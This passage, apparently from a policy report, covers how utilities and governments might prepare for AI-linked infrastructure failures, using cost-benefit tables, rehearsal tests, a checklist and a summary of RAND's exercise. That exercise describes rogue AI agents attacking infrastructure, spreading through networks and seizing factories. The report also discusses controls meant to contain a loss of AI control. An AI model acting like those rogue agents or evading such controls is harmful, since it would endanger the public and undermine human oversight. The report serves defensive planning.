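| Food stocks | Some: cover weeks of disrupted deliveries | Little: the trouble usually ends before food runs out | Little: most repairs take days | Little: staff can order by phone | High: shops would empty within days | Some: the threat may outlast the stock |
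| Household supplies | High: cover the first days without water or shops | High: most such failures are short | High: cover most of the repair time | Some: cover a few days of empty shelves | Some: cover only the start | Little: run out in the first week |
| Farming plans | Little: industry should recover before the next harvest | Little: farms barely notice a few lost days | Little: factories soon reopen | Little: farmers can manage without the AI | Some: needed if factories stay shut past sowing time | High: industry may be down for years |
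| Island stockpiles | Some: an island that escaped could send parts | Little: the trouble ends before a ship arrives | Little: repairs come by download, not by sea | Little: the island may use the same provider | High: supply people while trade is stopped | Some: the AI may reach the island too |

Isolated running, backup radio and household supplies help in at least five of the six classes, including the kinds of failure that had begun to appear by late 2026. Farming plans and island stockpiles matter mainly in the two classes supported only by argument. They could still be worth the money, because the losses in those classes would be much larger.

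The ratings also assume that the other preparations are in place, so it is often better to buy modest amounts of several things that work together than a large amount of one. The list omits medicine supply, which Gruetzemacher names, along with food and power, as a priority for surviving a deliberate shut-off. A health service would want to add a row for it.

### Expected value

To choose between preparations, a planner also has to consider how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. One way is to calculate a preparation's expected net value, V, over a fixed period such as ten years:

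V = Σ (p × L × a) − C

For each scenario, p is the probability that it happens in that period, L is the loss if nobody has prepared, and a is the share of that loss the preparation would avoid. The planner multiplies the three, adds up the results for all scenarios and subtracts C, the cost of the preparation, including upkeep. Suppose a town has a 20% chance of an attack on its waterworks that would cost it £20 million, and isolated running would avoid 60% of the loss. The expected saving is £2.4 million, so if isolated running costs £1 million, its expected net value is £1.4 million.

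A planner can estimate the share of the loss that a preparation would avoid by tracing the same failure with and without it. Past events give some idea of the loss. Jackson cites estimates that the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 cost American firms more than $5 billion and the world about $13 billion. Insurers also estimate losses from hypothetical disasters every year under TRIP, the US government's terrorism insurance programme. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* gives the example of a cyberattack that takes down several cloud-computing platforms.

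The probability is the hardest number to estimate, because almost no past outages resemble the worst scenarios. In October 2025, researchers at RAND published a cost-benefit approach that works out what would have to be true for a measure against AI risk to be worth its cost. In the example above, isolated running pays for itself if the chance of an attack is at least 8.3%, because 8.3% of £12 million is £1 million. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree that it is above 8.3%.

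### Regret, and when the two rules disagree

Another rule uses regret instead of probabilities. The regret of a choice in a scenario is how much worse it turns out than the best choice for that scenario. A cautious planner finds the largest possible regret for each choice and picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

Take an invented town that can spend £1 million on either isolated running at its waterworks or a food store. It considers two emergencies and assumes that at most one will happen in the next ten years:

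- An AI-assisted attack stops the waterworks for two weeks. The probability is 20% and the loss £20 million. Isolated running would avoid 60% of the loss, and the food store 5%.
- The authorities cut the region's power for three weeks to stop an AI. The probability is 1% and the loss £200 million. Isolated running would avoid 5% of the loss, and the food store 40%.

The next table gives the saving in each case, after subtracting the £1 million.

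| Choice | Attack | Power shut-off | Neither | Expected net value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated running | £11 million | £9 million | −£1 million | £1.5 million | £70 million |
| Food store | £0 | £79 million | −£1 million | £0 | £11 million |
| Nothing | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 | £79 million |

Isolated running has the higher expected value, but the food store carries less potential regret. A town without a food store would be £70 million worse off in a power shut-off, while a town with one would be £11 million worse off in an attack.

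If the probability of an attack stays at 20%, the two purchases have the same expected value when the probability of a shut-off is 3.1%. This is isolated running's £2.2 million advantage on attacks divided by the food store's £70 million advantage in a shut-off. Above 3.1%, the food store is the better purchase under both rules. The town therefore doesn't need to know the exact probability. If every estimate it can find is below 2%, it can choose isolated running with some confidence. If the estimates range from 0.5% to 10%, expected value doesn't show which purchase is better, and regret is a reasonable tie-breaker.

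Regret on its own is a poor guide because the result would be the same if the shut-off had a one-in-a-million chance, so anyone could justify a preparation by inventing a large enough disaster. But expected value can also mislead a town, which can't average its losses over many tries. At the national level, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes a similarly cautious view, arguing that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and keep its long-term options open.

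The town could also split the money. The first part of a preparation often does the most good, so suppose that half the money buys two-thirds of the benefit. Spending £500,000 on each preparation then has an expected net value of £1.33 million. This is only slightly below the best figure, and many towns would accept the difference because the largest regret falls from £70 million to £20 million.

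A planner with a limited budget could therefore spend it in this order:

1. Fix whatever costs almost nothing, such as factory passwords and missing paper copies of plans.
2. Buy a small amount of each preparation that helps in most classes, such as battery-powered radios and practice in running pumps by hand.
3. For each expensive item, work out the probability at which it would pay for itself, and drop it if no serious estimate is that high.
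4. Look for the scenario with the largest remaining regret, and move some money there if the town could not recover from it.

### Preparing for a loss of industry compared with AI safety research

In 2021 Denkenberger and colleagues made a calculation of this kind for the whole world. They asked whether an extra dollar would do more for humanity's long-term future if spent on preparing for a loss of industry or on safety research for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well as people. The preparations would be the shortwave radio network described earlier, tested instructions for meeting basic needs and farming by hand, and government response plans. They included no stockpiles, and rejected storing years' worth of food as too expensive.

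Because the inputs were so uncertain, they gave each one a range of values with different probabilities. Using a method closely related to Monte Carlo simulation, a computer drew one value from every range, calculated the result and repeated this until it had 32,000 results. Their "confidence" that preparation is the better use of money is the share of results in which it was better.

They ran the calculation with two sets of inputs. Model 1 combines estimates, mostly Denkenberger's, with a poll at a 2018 conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Model 2 uses the estimates of co-author Anders Sandberg.

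| Input (average) | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of losing nearly all industry worldwide | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Chance per year of losing a tenth of industry | 3% | 0.4% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost if all industry fails | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the preparation would avoid | 40% | 3% |
| How long the preparation lasts | 25 years | 20 years |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |

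Multiplying the averages for a worldwide loss, as in the formula above, gives a value per dollar of preparation about 200 times as high in Model 1 as in Model 2. The full simulation gives a factor of roughly 300. The biggest reason for the gap between the models is the share of the loss that preparation would avoid, which differs by a factor of 13.

The results compare preparation with AI safety research at a point where the latter has already received $3 billion.

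| Money for preparation | Model 1: average value compared with AI safety | Model 1: confidence | Model 2: average value compared with AI safety | Model 2: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar at the time | 5,000 times | Over 99% | 20 times | 99% |
| The average dollar of the programme | 100 times | 95% | 0.2 times | 76% |
| The last dollar of the programme | 20 times | 88% | 0.05 times | 50% |

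The last dollar is the 30-millionth in Model 1. For Model 2, the paper gives it as the 30-, 40- or 50-millionth in different places, but the choice makes little difference to the conclusion.

In Model 2, preparation is worth only 0.2 times as much as AI safety research on average but comes out ahead 76% of the time, because much of the research's average value comes from a small chance of an enormous benefit. Similarly, a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of £1,000 is worth £100 on average, five times as much as a £20 note, but the note turns out to be worth more nine times out of ten.

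The 99% figures depend heavily on how little anyone had spent on preparation. Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. They put that total at under $100,000, so the next dollar was worth about 300 times as much as the 30-millionth. This supports starting with a modest programme, but it is much weaker evidence about how large the programme should become.

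The inputs are weak. The conference audience answered the poll after hearing a presentation on the subject, and chose from broad ranges. Half the respondents thought a worldwide loss of industry would destroy between 10% and 100% of humanity's potential, and all of them were counted as 30%. Model 2 rests on one person's judgement. Two of the four authors also worked for ALLFED, which researches this kind of preparation. But the authors tested how fragile the result was, and found that reversing it for the next dollar took four pessimistic inputs at once in Model 2 and seven in Model 1.

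Denkenberger and colleagues posted a draft online that claimed one could say "with 99%-100% confidence" that preparation was the better investment. A reader objected, and the researchers agreed that it would be better to call this the model's result. The draft also states that AI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total.

The AI half of the comparison is badly out of date. The paper describes the AI of its time as able to do only specific tasks, such as playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI investment in 2026 was on course to exceed the annual output of one of the world's 30 largest economies. The $3 billion for safety research also looks small beside newer proposals. In an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026),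 the economist Charles Jones puts the best level of spending on AI risk at 1% of American GDP or more, over $310 billion a year. Safety research is worth more if the danger from AI is larger or closer than the model assumed, but the next dollar is worth less if funders have already paid for the most useful research. Nobody can tell which effect is stronger without new inputs to the model.

The two causes overlap more than the comparison suggests, because preparing for a loss of industry would also help if the authorities cut the power to stop a rogue AI, a case Denkenberger and colleagues mention.

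Some governments will also refuse to judge preparations by their effects on the far future. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending more on preventing catastrophes. A town council can therefore use the formula above and count only people alive today.

### Against a far more capable AI

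Radios and diesel tanks keep their value in other scenarios even if they would avoid none of the loss caused by an AI that can out-think everyone who relies on them. If the invented town thought there was a 50% chance of such an AI appearing within ten years, and halved its other probabilities, isolated running would still have an expected net value of £250,000. The food store would have an expected net loss of £500,000, so the possibility of such an AI does weaken the case for preparations that only just pay for themselves.

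In reply, Gruetzemacher proposes adding the physical controls described earlier, which no network command can bypass. The idea builds on RAND security research that aims to close off an AI's easy routes, leaving only those with a real chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people. The idea is more convincing for a few well-guarded switches than for a whole economy.

Most of the eight preparations keep people alive while the authorities try to contain an AI. They don't restrict the AI itself, so they help only if regaining control is still possible.

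### Preparation and prevention

Preparation may also distract from prevention by using up money or making people careless. The two do compete for money from charities and national AI budgets. They compete less for a water company's money, since its diesel budget would never have paid for AI research.

Carelessness is harder to measure. Denkenberger and colleagues note that people who know of a backup plan might do less to protect the grid, but that a terrorist who knows of it might see less point in attacking. In Model 1 they let the combined effect range from about 3% worse to 3% better, and in Model 2 they set it to zero. Both figures are guesses. An AI company could also use public preparations as an excuse to release a riskier model. Regulators could prevent this by ignoring those preparations when they judge whether a model is safe to release.

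The argument for preparing as well as trying to prevent harm is that prevention has limits. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that change which AI capabilities exist and who can use them from measures that reduce the harm those capabilities do. It calls the second kind adaptation and gives several reasons why the first kind will become less effective. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper over time, so more groups can do it. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove safeguards from models they can download. Thieves can also steal models that developers meant to keep private.

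Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoiding a harmful use of AI, defending against it, and remedying the damage. For a cyberattack on infrastructure, better detection of intruders might deter attackers, stronger cyber defences might stop them, and redundant equipment and rapid repair would limit the damage if they got through. Most of the eight preparations are remedies, and funding only those would neglect cheaper ways to stop an attack earlier.

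The Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, made societal resilience its own research area in 2026. Bengio and colleagues explain that a growing number of misuse and malfunction incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It is also uncertain how well legal and policy safeguards work, so *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American experts to find the most promising ones.

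*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares the task with road safety. The essay describes how seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving brought road deaths down from around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. The comparison is encouraging, but it makes the task look easier than it is. Engineers could learn from frequent crashes over decades, whereas AI changes within months and a worldwide infrastructure failure may happen only once. Climate policy is a closer match, since governments cut emissions and build flood defences at the same time. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

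None of this proves that a particular preparation works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports resilience as an extra layer of defence, but describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

### The cost in efficiency

Companies adopt AI partly to save money, and a company that keeps its old methods as a fallback gives up some of the saving. Jackson accepts that fallbacks can be less efficient and cost money to maintain, but argues that a company or country should aim for the largest benefit after subtracting the cost of accidents.

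The argument starts from Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, which argues that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. AI agents add complexity and speed, so Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" even where people take precautions. In a survey Jackson cites, almost a quarter of companies already using AI made at least moderate use of agents, but only one in five had a mature way of governing them.

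Jackson then imagines two countries, one that gets advanced AI first and another that gets it later but has 5% lower accident costs. As an invented example, suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and accidents cost the leader 96. The leader gains 4 a year, and the runner-up, whose accidents cost 91.2, gains 8.8. With a five-year head start, the leader is 20 ahead when the runner-up begins, but the runner-up overtakes it just over four years later. If accidents cost the leader 102 a year, it loses 2 a year, while the runner-up still gains 3.1.

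The 5% matters so much here only because costs and benefits are nearly equal. If accidents cost the leader 20 a year, it gains 80 and the runner-up 81, so catching up would take 400 years. The runner-up's advantage would also disappear if its precautions cost more than they saved. Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less when accidents do little damage. The argument is a good reason to insure against an accident-prone future, but it doesn't show that such a future is likely.

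Jackson also notes that many of these measures work whatever caused the failure. A town can use its backup radio when the phones go down without first finding out whether the cause was a storm, an AI, a foreign government or a careless technician. A planner can add ordinary disasters to the formula as extra scenarios, and their higher probabilities may justify a purchase that the AI scenarios alone would not.

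The same arithmetic applies to a single company. A water company that saves £2 million a year with AI might spend £300,000 a year on keeping manual controls and staff who can use them. The spending is worthwhile if it avoids a £6 million loss at least once every 20 years.

The company may still decline to pay, because its customers would bear much of the £6 million. It may also worry that a failure at a less careful supplier or neighbour will shut it down anyway, a problem Jackson recalls from American efforts to protect infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Companies can agree on shared precautions, or a regulator can require all of them to meet the same minimum standard, so that none loses business by paying for precautions.

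## Rehearsing the plan and settling who gives the orders

Counting a water company's generators and hand-operated valves doesn't tell a regulator whether staff can keep the water running with them. Suppose a plan has 20 steps that all have to work, such as finding the right key, starting the generator and reaching the fuel supplier. If each step independently has a 95% chance of working, the whole plan has a 36% chance. If rehearsals raise each step's chance to 99%, the plan's chance rises to 82%.

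AI makes rehearsal more important because people forget how to do work they no longer do. CyberScoop quotes official guidance saying that heavy reliance on AI may cause operators to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that AI is spreading through American infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

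Passing one test isn't strong evidence that a plan works. One that works only half the time has an even chance of passing a single test, but a one-in-16 chance of passing four in a row. The tests should also take place under different conditions, because a team that has only practised on a weekday morning in May, with its best engineer present, knows little about how it would cope on a January night without that engineer.

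### Four tests, from a discussion to a joint exercise

The pass marks below are suggestions for a utility that has never run in isolation.

| Test | What people do | Pass mark | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Managers and shift staff talk through a failure for two hours, using only the paper plan | They can name who gives each order, and every gap they find has an owner and a date | Whether any equipment works |
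| Partial disconnection | Staff cut one site off from office and supplier links and run it by hand | 24 hours without outside links and with normal service | Faults that several sites share |
| Full isolation | Staff cut off all vital systems at once | 72 hours without outside links, including a fuel delivery and the rebuilding of one controller from offline copies | Shortages, and failures at other companies |
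| Joint exercise | Power, phone, water and food companies switch off mains power and outside links at their own sites | 24 hours in which orders get through by radio, food leaves the depot on paper orders, and engineers restart an isolated piece of grid | Long outages, and how the public behaves |

A 24-hour test includes a night shift and both daily peaks in water use. The median American site with a generator has enough fuel for 72 hours, so a site that starts a 72-hour test with a full tank might finish without needing a delivery. It could start with the tank a third full so that the test includes a delivery, and keep a loaded tanker nearby in case something goes wrong.

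The imaginary water company described earlier needed five extra people on duty at all hours to run by hand. At £30 an hour, a 72-hour test would cost it £10,800 in wages. A company that passes could double the length of each new test, and after five doublings the test would last 96 days, just beyond the Australian target of three months. Few companies will get that far, but each longer test will show whether they can run by hand for that long, which they would otherwise have to guess.

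Tests on live equipment need a stopping rule, such as reconnecting if a tank falls below half full. A test that stops early is still useful if someone records when and why it stopped. If a manager treats every early stop as a disgrace, staff will soon run only easy tests.

A joint exercise can find faults that no company would find alone. Staff at the toy town's food depot could have tested their generator successfully every month without discovering that the depot depended on the telephone exchange's batteries. The exercise doesn't have to cut power to any homes, since each company can switch off the supply to its own buildings.

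### RAND's exercise with rogue AI agents

Governments need rehearsals too. RAND ran its *Infinite Potential* exercise on rogue AI agents four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different people each time. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The participants in each two-hour session played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

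In the first half, the players learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. It had targeted driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and there were reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody told the players who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, when the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading through the world's networks and had begun taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

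The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would discourage a move against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so they badly wanted proof of who was responsible.

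They also looked for steps worth taking no matter who was to blame. These included strengthening the cyber defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a waterworks is another such step, since it shuts out any intruder.

Besides lacking proof, the players didn't know which systems to shut down first, or whether the government could organise a wide shutdown at all. They had nothing better to work from than the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which names whole industries. They also had no estimates of the harm their emergency measures would do. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the phone network, so the government would need another way to reach companies and allies.

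Players also disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to help, possibly by destroying machines that could be dangerous. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. The two groups that discussed this agreed only that the government would need to tell people something.

The exercise was a discussion, so nobody had to carry out an order. RAND names several departments that the serving officials who took part came from, but Energy and Homeland Security aren't among them, and it mentions no utility staff. People who run a grid could have told the players what operators can switch off and what happens next. The organisers also supplied proof of who was responsible after one week, which may be faster than in a real attack. More than two weeks after the attack on Minnesota's water systems, the FBI had not publicly named a culprit.

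RAND plans further runs in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly or may have better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four could show which improvement changes players' decisions most.

### When a malfunction becomes an emergency

In another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. AI developers' safety frameworks handled escalation differently, and experts didn't agree on the best warning signs.

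The study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers should write down how they would escalate an incident, rehearse the procedure regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments should consider making developers report incidents, and should protect employees who raise the alarm. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

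Most of this advice is for governments and AI companies. A utility can't wait for them to agree, and its staff can't diagnose an AI, so its threshold should depend on what its own equipment does. For example, a night-shift worker can check whether two breakers have opened without an order in the past hour.

### Who may give the order, and who may reverse it

In Countershift, a 90-day campaign that began on 30 November 2026, the FBI is urging organisations to settle who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services (Mboizi, 2026, *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response*). Attackers using the ARTEX tool reportedly went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, though the FBI didn't say how common that was (Otto, 2026, *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*). If staff notice such an intruder after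 two hours and need another 90 minutes to reach the one manager who can approve a disconnection, the intruder will already have privileged access when the order comes.

The following table suggests how a plan could divide the decisions. A plan can't create legal powers, so a lawyer should check each row.

| Decision | Who gives the order | Evidence needed | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a utility's controls from all networks | The shift supervisor, without asking anyone | Equipment does something nobody ordered, or a government agency gives a specific warning | The head of operations and the head of security together, after checking the equipment |
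| Ration fuel | A named regional official | Stocks would last less than ten days at normal use, and deliveries are uncertain | The same official, once deliveries have matched normal use for a week |
| Shut a public data network | A government minister | Two independent sources show that the network is spreading the harm, and a narrower cut has failed or would be too slow | The minister, with the agreement of technical experts who did not advise the shutdown |

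The supervisor needs this authority in writing, along with a promise that the company won't punish a reasonable false alarm. Each person in the table also needs two deputies, because that person may be ill or unreachable by phone. Fuel rationing is the easiest of the three decisions to justify, since the official can base it on how much fuel is in the tanks without knowing why the lorries stopped.

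In the United States, some emergency powers depend on what caused the emergency. Under the Federal Power Act, the president can declare a grid security emergency in writing, and the energy secretary can then order grid companies to take emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time. The law covers malicious electronic acts, physical attacks and solar storms, but it is unclear whether it covers an AI agent that blacks out a region by mistake. The Communications Act lets the president close wire networks during a war or threat of war, but a rogue AI with no country behind it may not count as either. Whether an order is lawful, and whether it is wise, could therefore depend on proving who or what was responsible.

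In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, whoever or whatever caused it. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them. The Energy Act 1976 also lets ministers control the supply and use of fuel.

Time limits like these stop emergency powers from outlasting the emergency, but reconnecting a network just because an order has expired could undo the containment of an AI. Officials should treat the expiry date as a deadline for a new decision and start preparing that decision several days earlier.

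### Which American agency is in charge

Several federal agencies would respond to a large attack. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024) made CISA the national coordinator for the security and resilience of infrastructure. The FBI leads the "threat response", a presidential directive's term for investigating, collecting evidence, finding other victims and looking for ways to disrupt the attackers.

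Investigators such as the FBI may want to examine a computer that the waterworks' engineers want to wipe so they can get the pumps running again. A utility that keeps spare drives can rebuild the system on a new drive and give investigators the old one.

CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from a research organisation in Washington, identifies a bigger problem: CISA coordinates the response but has no clear power to direct other agencies. CSIS makes five proposals:

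- Make it easier for civilian agencies and the military to work together.
- Expand the Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a forum that brings agencies together in a national cyber emergency.
- Keep information flowing to companies and to state and local governments.
- Share intelligence on threats with companies and allies as attacks unfold.
- Encourage companies to build AI that detects and stops attacks.

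The second proposal would give the group a physical operations centre shared by CISA, the Department of Energy, the FBI, the armed forces, intelligence agencies and local governments. This is a sensible precaution against an attack that disrupts digital communications. But private companies own most American infrastructure and usually don't have to cooperate with the government. Officials at the centre would still need backup radio to reach those companies, and the companies would need to already have a reason to trust them. CSIS wants more companies to join exercises such as Cyber Storm, but CISA holds that exercise only every two years, so utilities need other practice too.

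### Acting too early and acting too late

The official who gives the order will have to do so before the evidence is complete. Suppose investigators need six hours to find out whether an attack is real. The official can act now and reverse the action if the alarm proves false, or wait for the answer. Acting now means losing the service for six hours, a loss of C. Waiting causes extra damage, D, but only if the attack is real. If p is the probability that it is real, acting now has the lower expected loss when p is greater than C/D. The figures below are invented.

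| Action | C: cost of acting now | D: extra damage from waiting, if the attack is real | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A water company disconnects its controls | £10,000 | £500,000 | 2% |
| A region shuts its public data network | £5 million | £20 million | 25% |
| A region shuts off its power | £40 million | £50 million | 80% |

The water company should act on a suspicion, because running by hand for six hours does little harm. Shutting down the data network requires much stronger evidence. The figure for power is probably too low, because engineers can't reliably restart a dead grid in six hours and some people would die without electricity. Gruetzemacher's demand for very high confidence before a deliberate blackout is consistent with this calculation.

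At exactly the 2% threshold, the company would disconnect unnecessarily 49 times for each real attack, and staff would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before the fiftieth. The company can avoid some of these disconnections by cutting only suppliers' remote access on a faint suspicion and saving full isolation for a stronger one. It can also treat each false alarm as a test and record how long the disconnection took and what went wrong.

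People tend to act sooner when they expect more attacks. The players in RAND's exercise said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards aggressive and disruptive measures. A frightened official can check that impulse against thresholds written down beforehand.

### How much outside help to expect

In *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*, Geller (2026) describes a shift in American policy from preventing attacks to coping with them. Federal help with this has been shrinking. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, though by the end of that year it was planning to recruit again. In *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*, Alger reported in September 2026 that, after its budget fell, the agency would cut back services that support critical infrastructure.

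Countershift offers some help in the meantime. It runs until 1 March 2027, involves all 55 FBI field offices and is open to organisations of any size, according to Caputo (2026), in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*. Five of its six aims are about keeping attackers out, for example by checking software updates for hidden code. The sixth, "Operate through disruption", is for organisations to find ways of working during an attack. A utility could use the campaign to meet its local FBI team before it needs their help.

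*Examining FBI’s New “Countershift” Cyber Resilience Initiative* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes John Strand, the owner of a security firm, who says that very little usually comes of campaigns like this one. Strand thinks the recommendations are solid but that many small towns need money to carry them out. The cuts at CISA would also hurt these towns most, since large companies can hire their own experts.

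Nine of those large companies, including JPMorgan Chase, AT&T and Consolidated Edison, founded the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure as operators lost faith in the federal government's ability and willingness to help, Utility Dive reports. Geller (2026) reports in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* that after the outages of November 2026, the alliance told chief executives to decide which assets matter most and to test their response and recovery. The OT Cyber Coalition calls for operational resilience to become a central aim of American AI security policy in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on roundtables with nearly 70 people from industry and government. Its 18 recommendations are for Congress and the administration, so a utility can't count on results this winter.

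### A one-page checklist for judging a plan

An assessor should ask for a document, a name or a date for each row, and treat "we would manage" as a no. A utility that fails row 3, 4 or 9 isn't ready, even if the rest of its plan looks good.

| | Ask about | Good enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scenarios | The plan covers a two-week attack and three months without data networks |
| 2 | Dependencies | Each vital system has a list of what it needs and the hour it would stop, and someone has checked the batteries and tanks |
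| 3 | Isolation | Staff ran all vital systems for 72 hours without outside links in the past year |
| 4 | People | A rota names enough trained staff to run by hand for as long as the plan requires |
| 5 | Supplies | Fuel, chemicals and spare parts last as long as the planned isolation, or deliveries don't depend on phones or card payments |
| 6 | Rebuilding | Staff have rebuilt a vital controller from offline copies and recorded how long it took |
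| 7 | Restart | The grid company knows how long the site can wait for power and what it needs to reconnect |
| 8 | Communications | Staff have reached the power company and local officials by radio, and used paper codes to check an order |
| 9 | Authority | The night shift can name who may disconnect, who may reconnect and two deputies for each |
| 10 | False alarms | Staff have a written promise that they won't be punished for a reasonable one |
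| 11 | Outside help | The plan still works if government agencies, suppliers and security firms don't answer for two weeks |
| 12 | Food and water | Staff and their families have supplies, and local shops can sell or hand out food without computers |
| 13 | Past tests | Every fault from the last test has been fixed, or has an owner, a date and a budget |
| 14 | Paper | A current printed copy is in every place where someone would need it |
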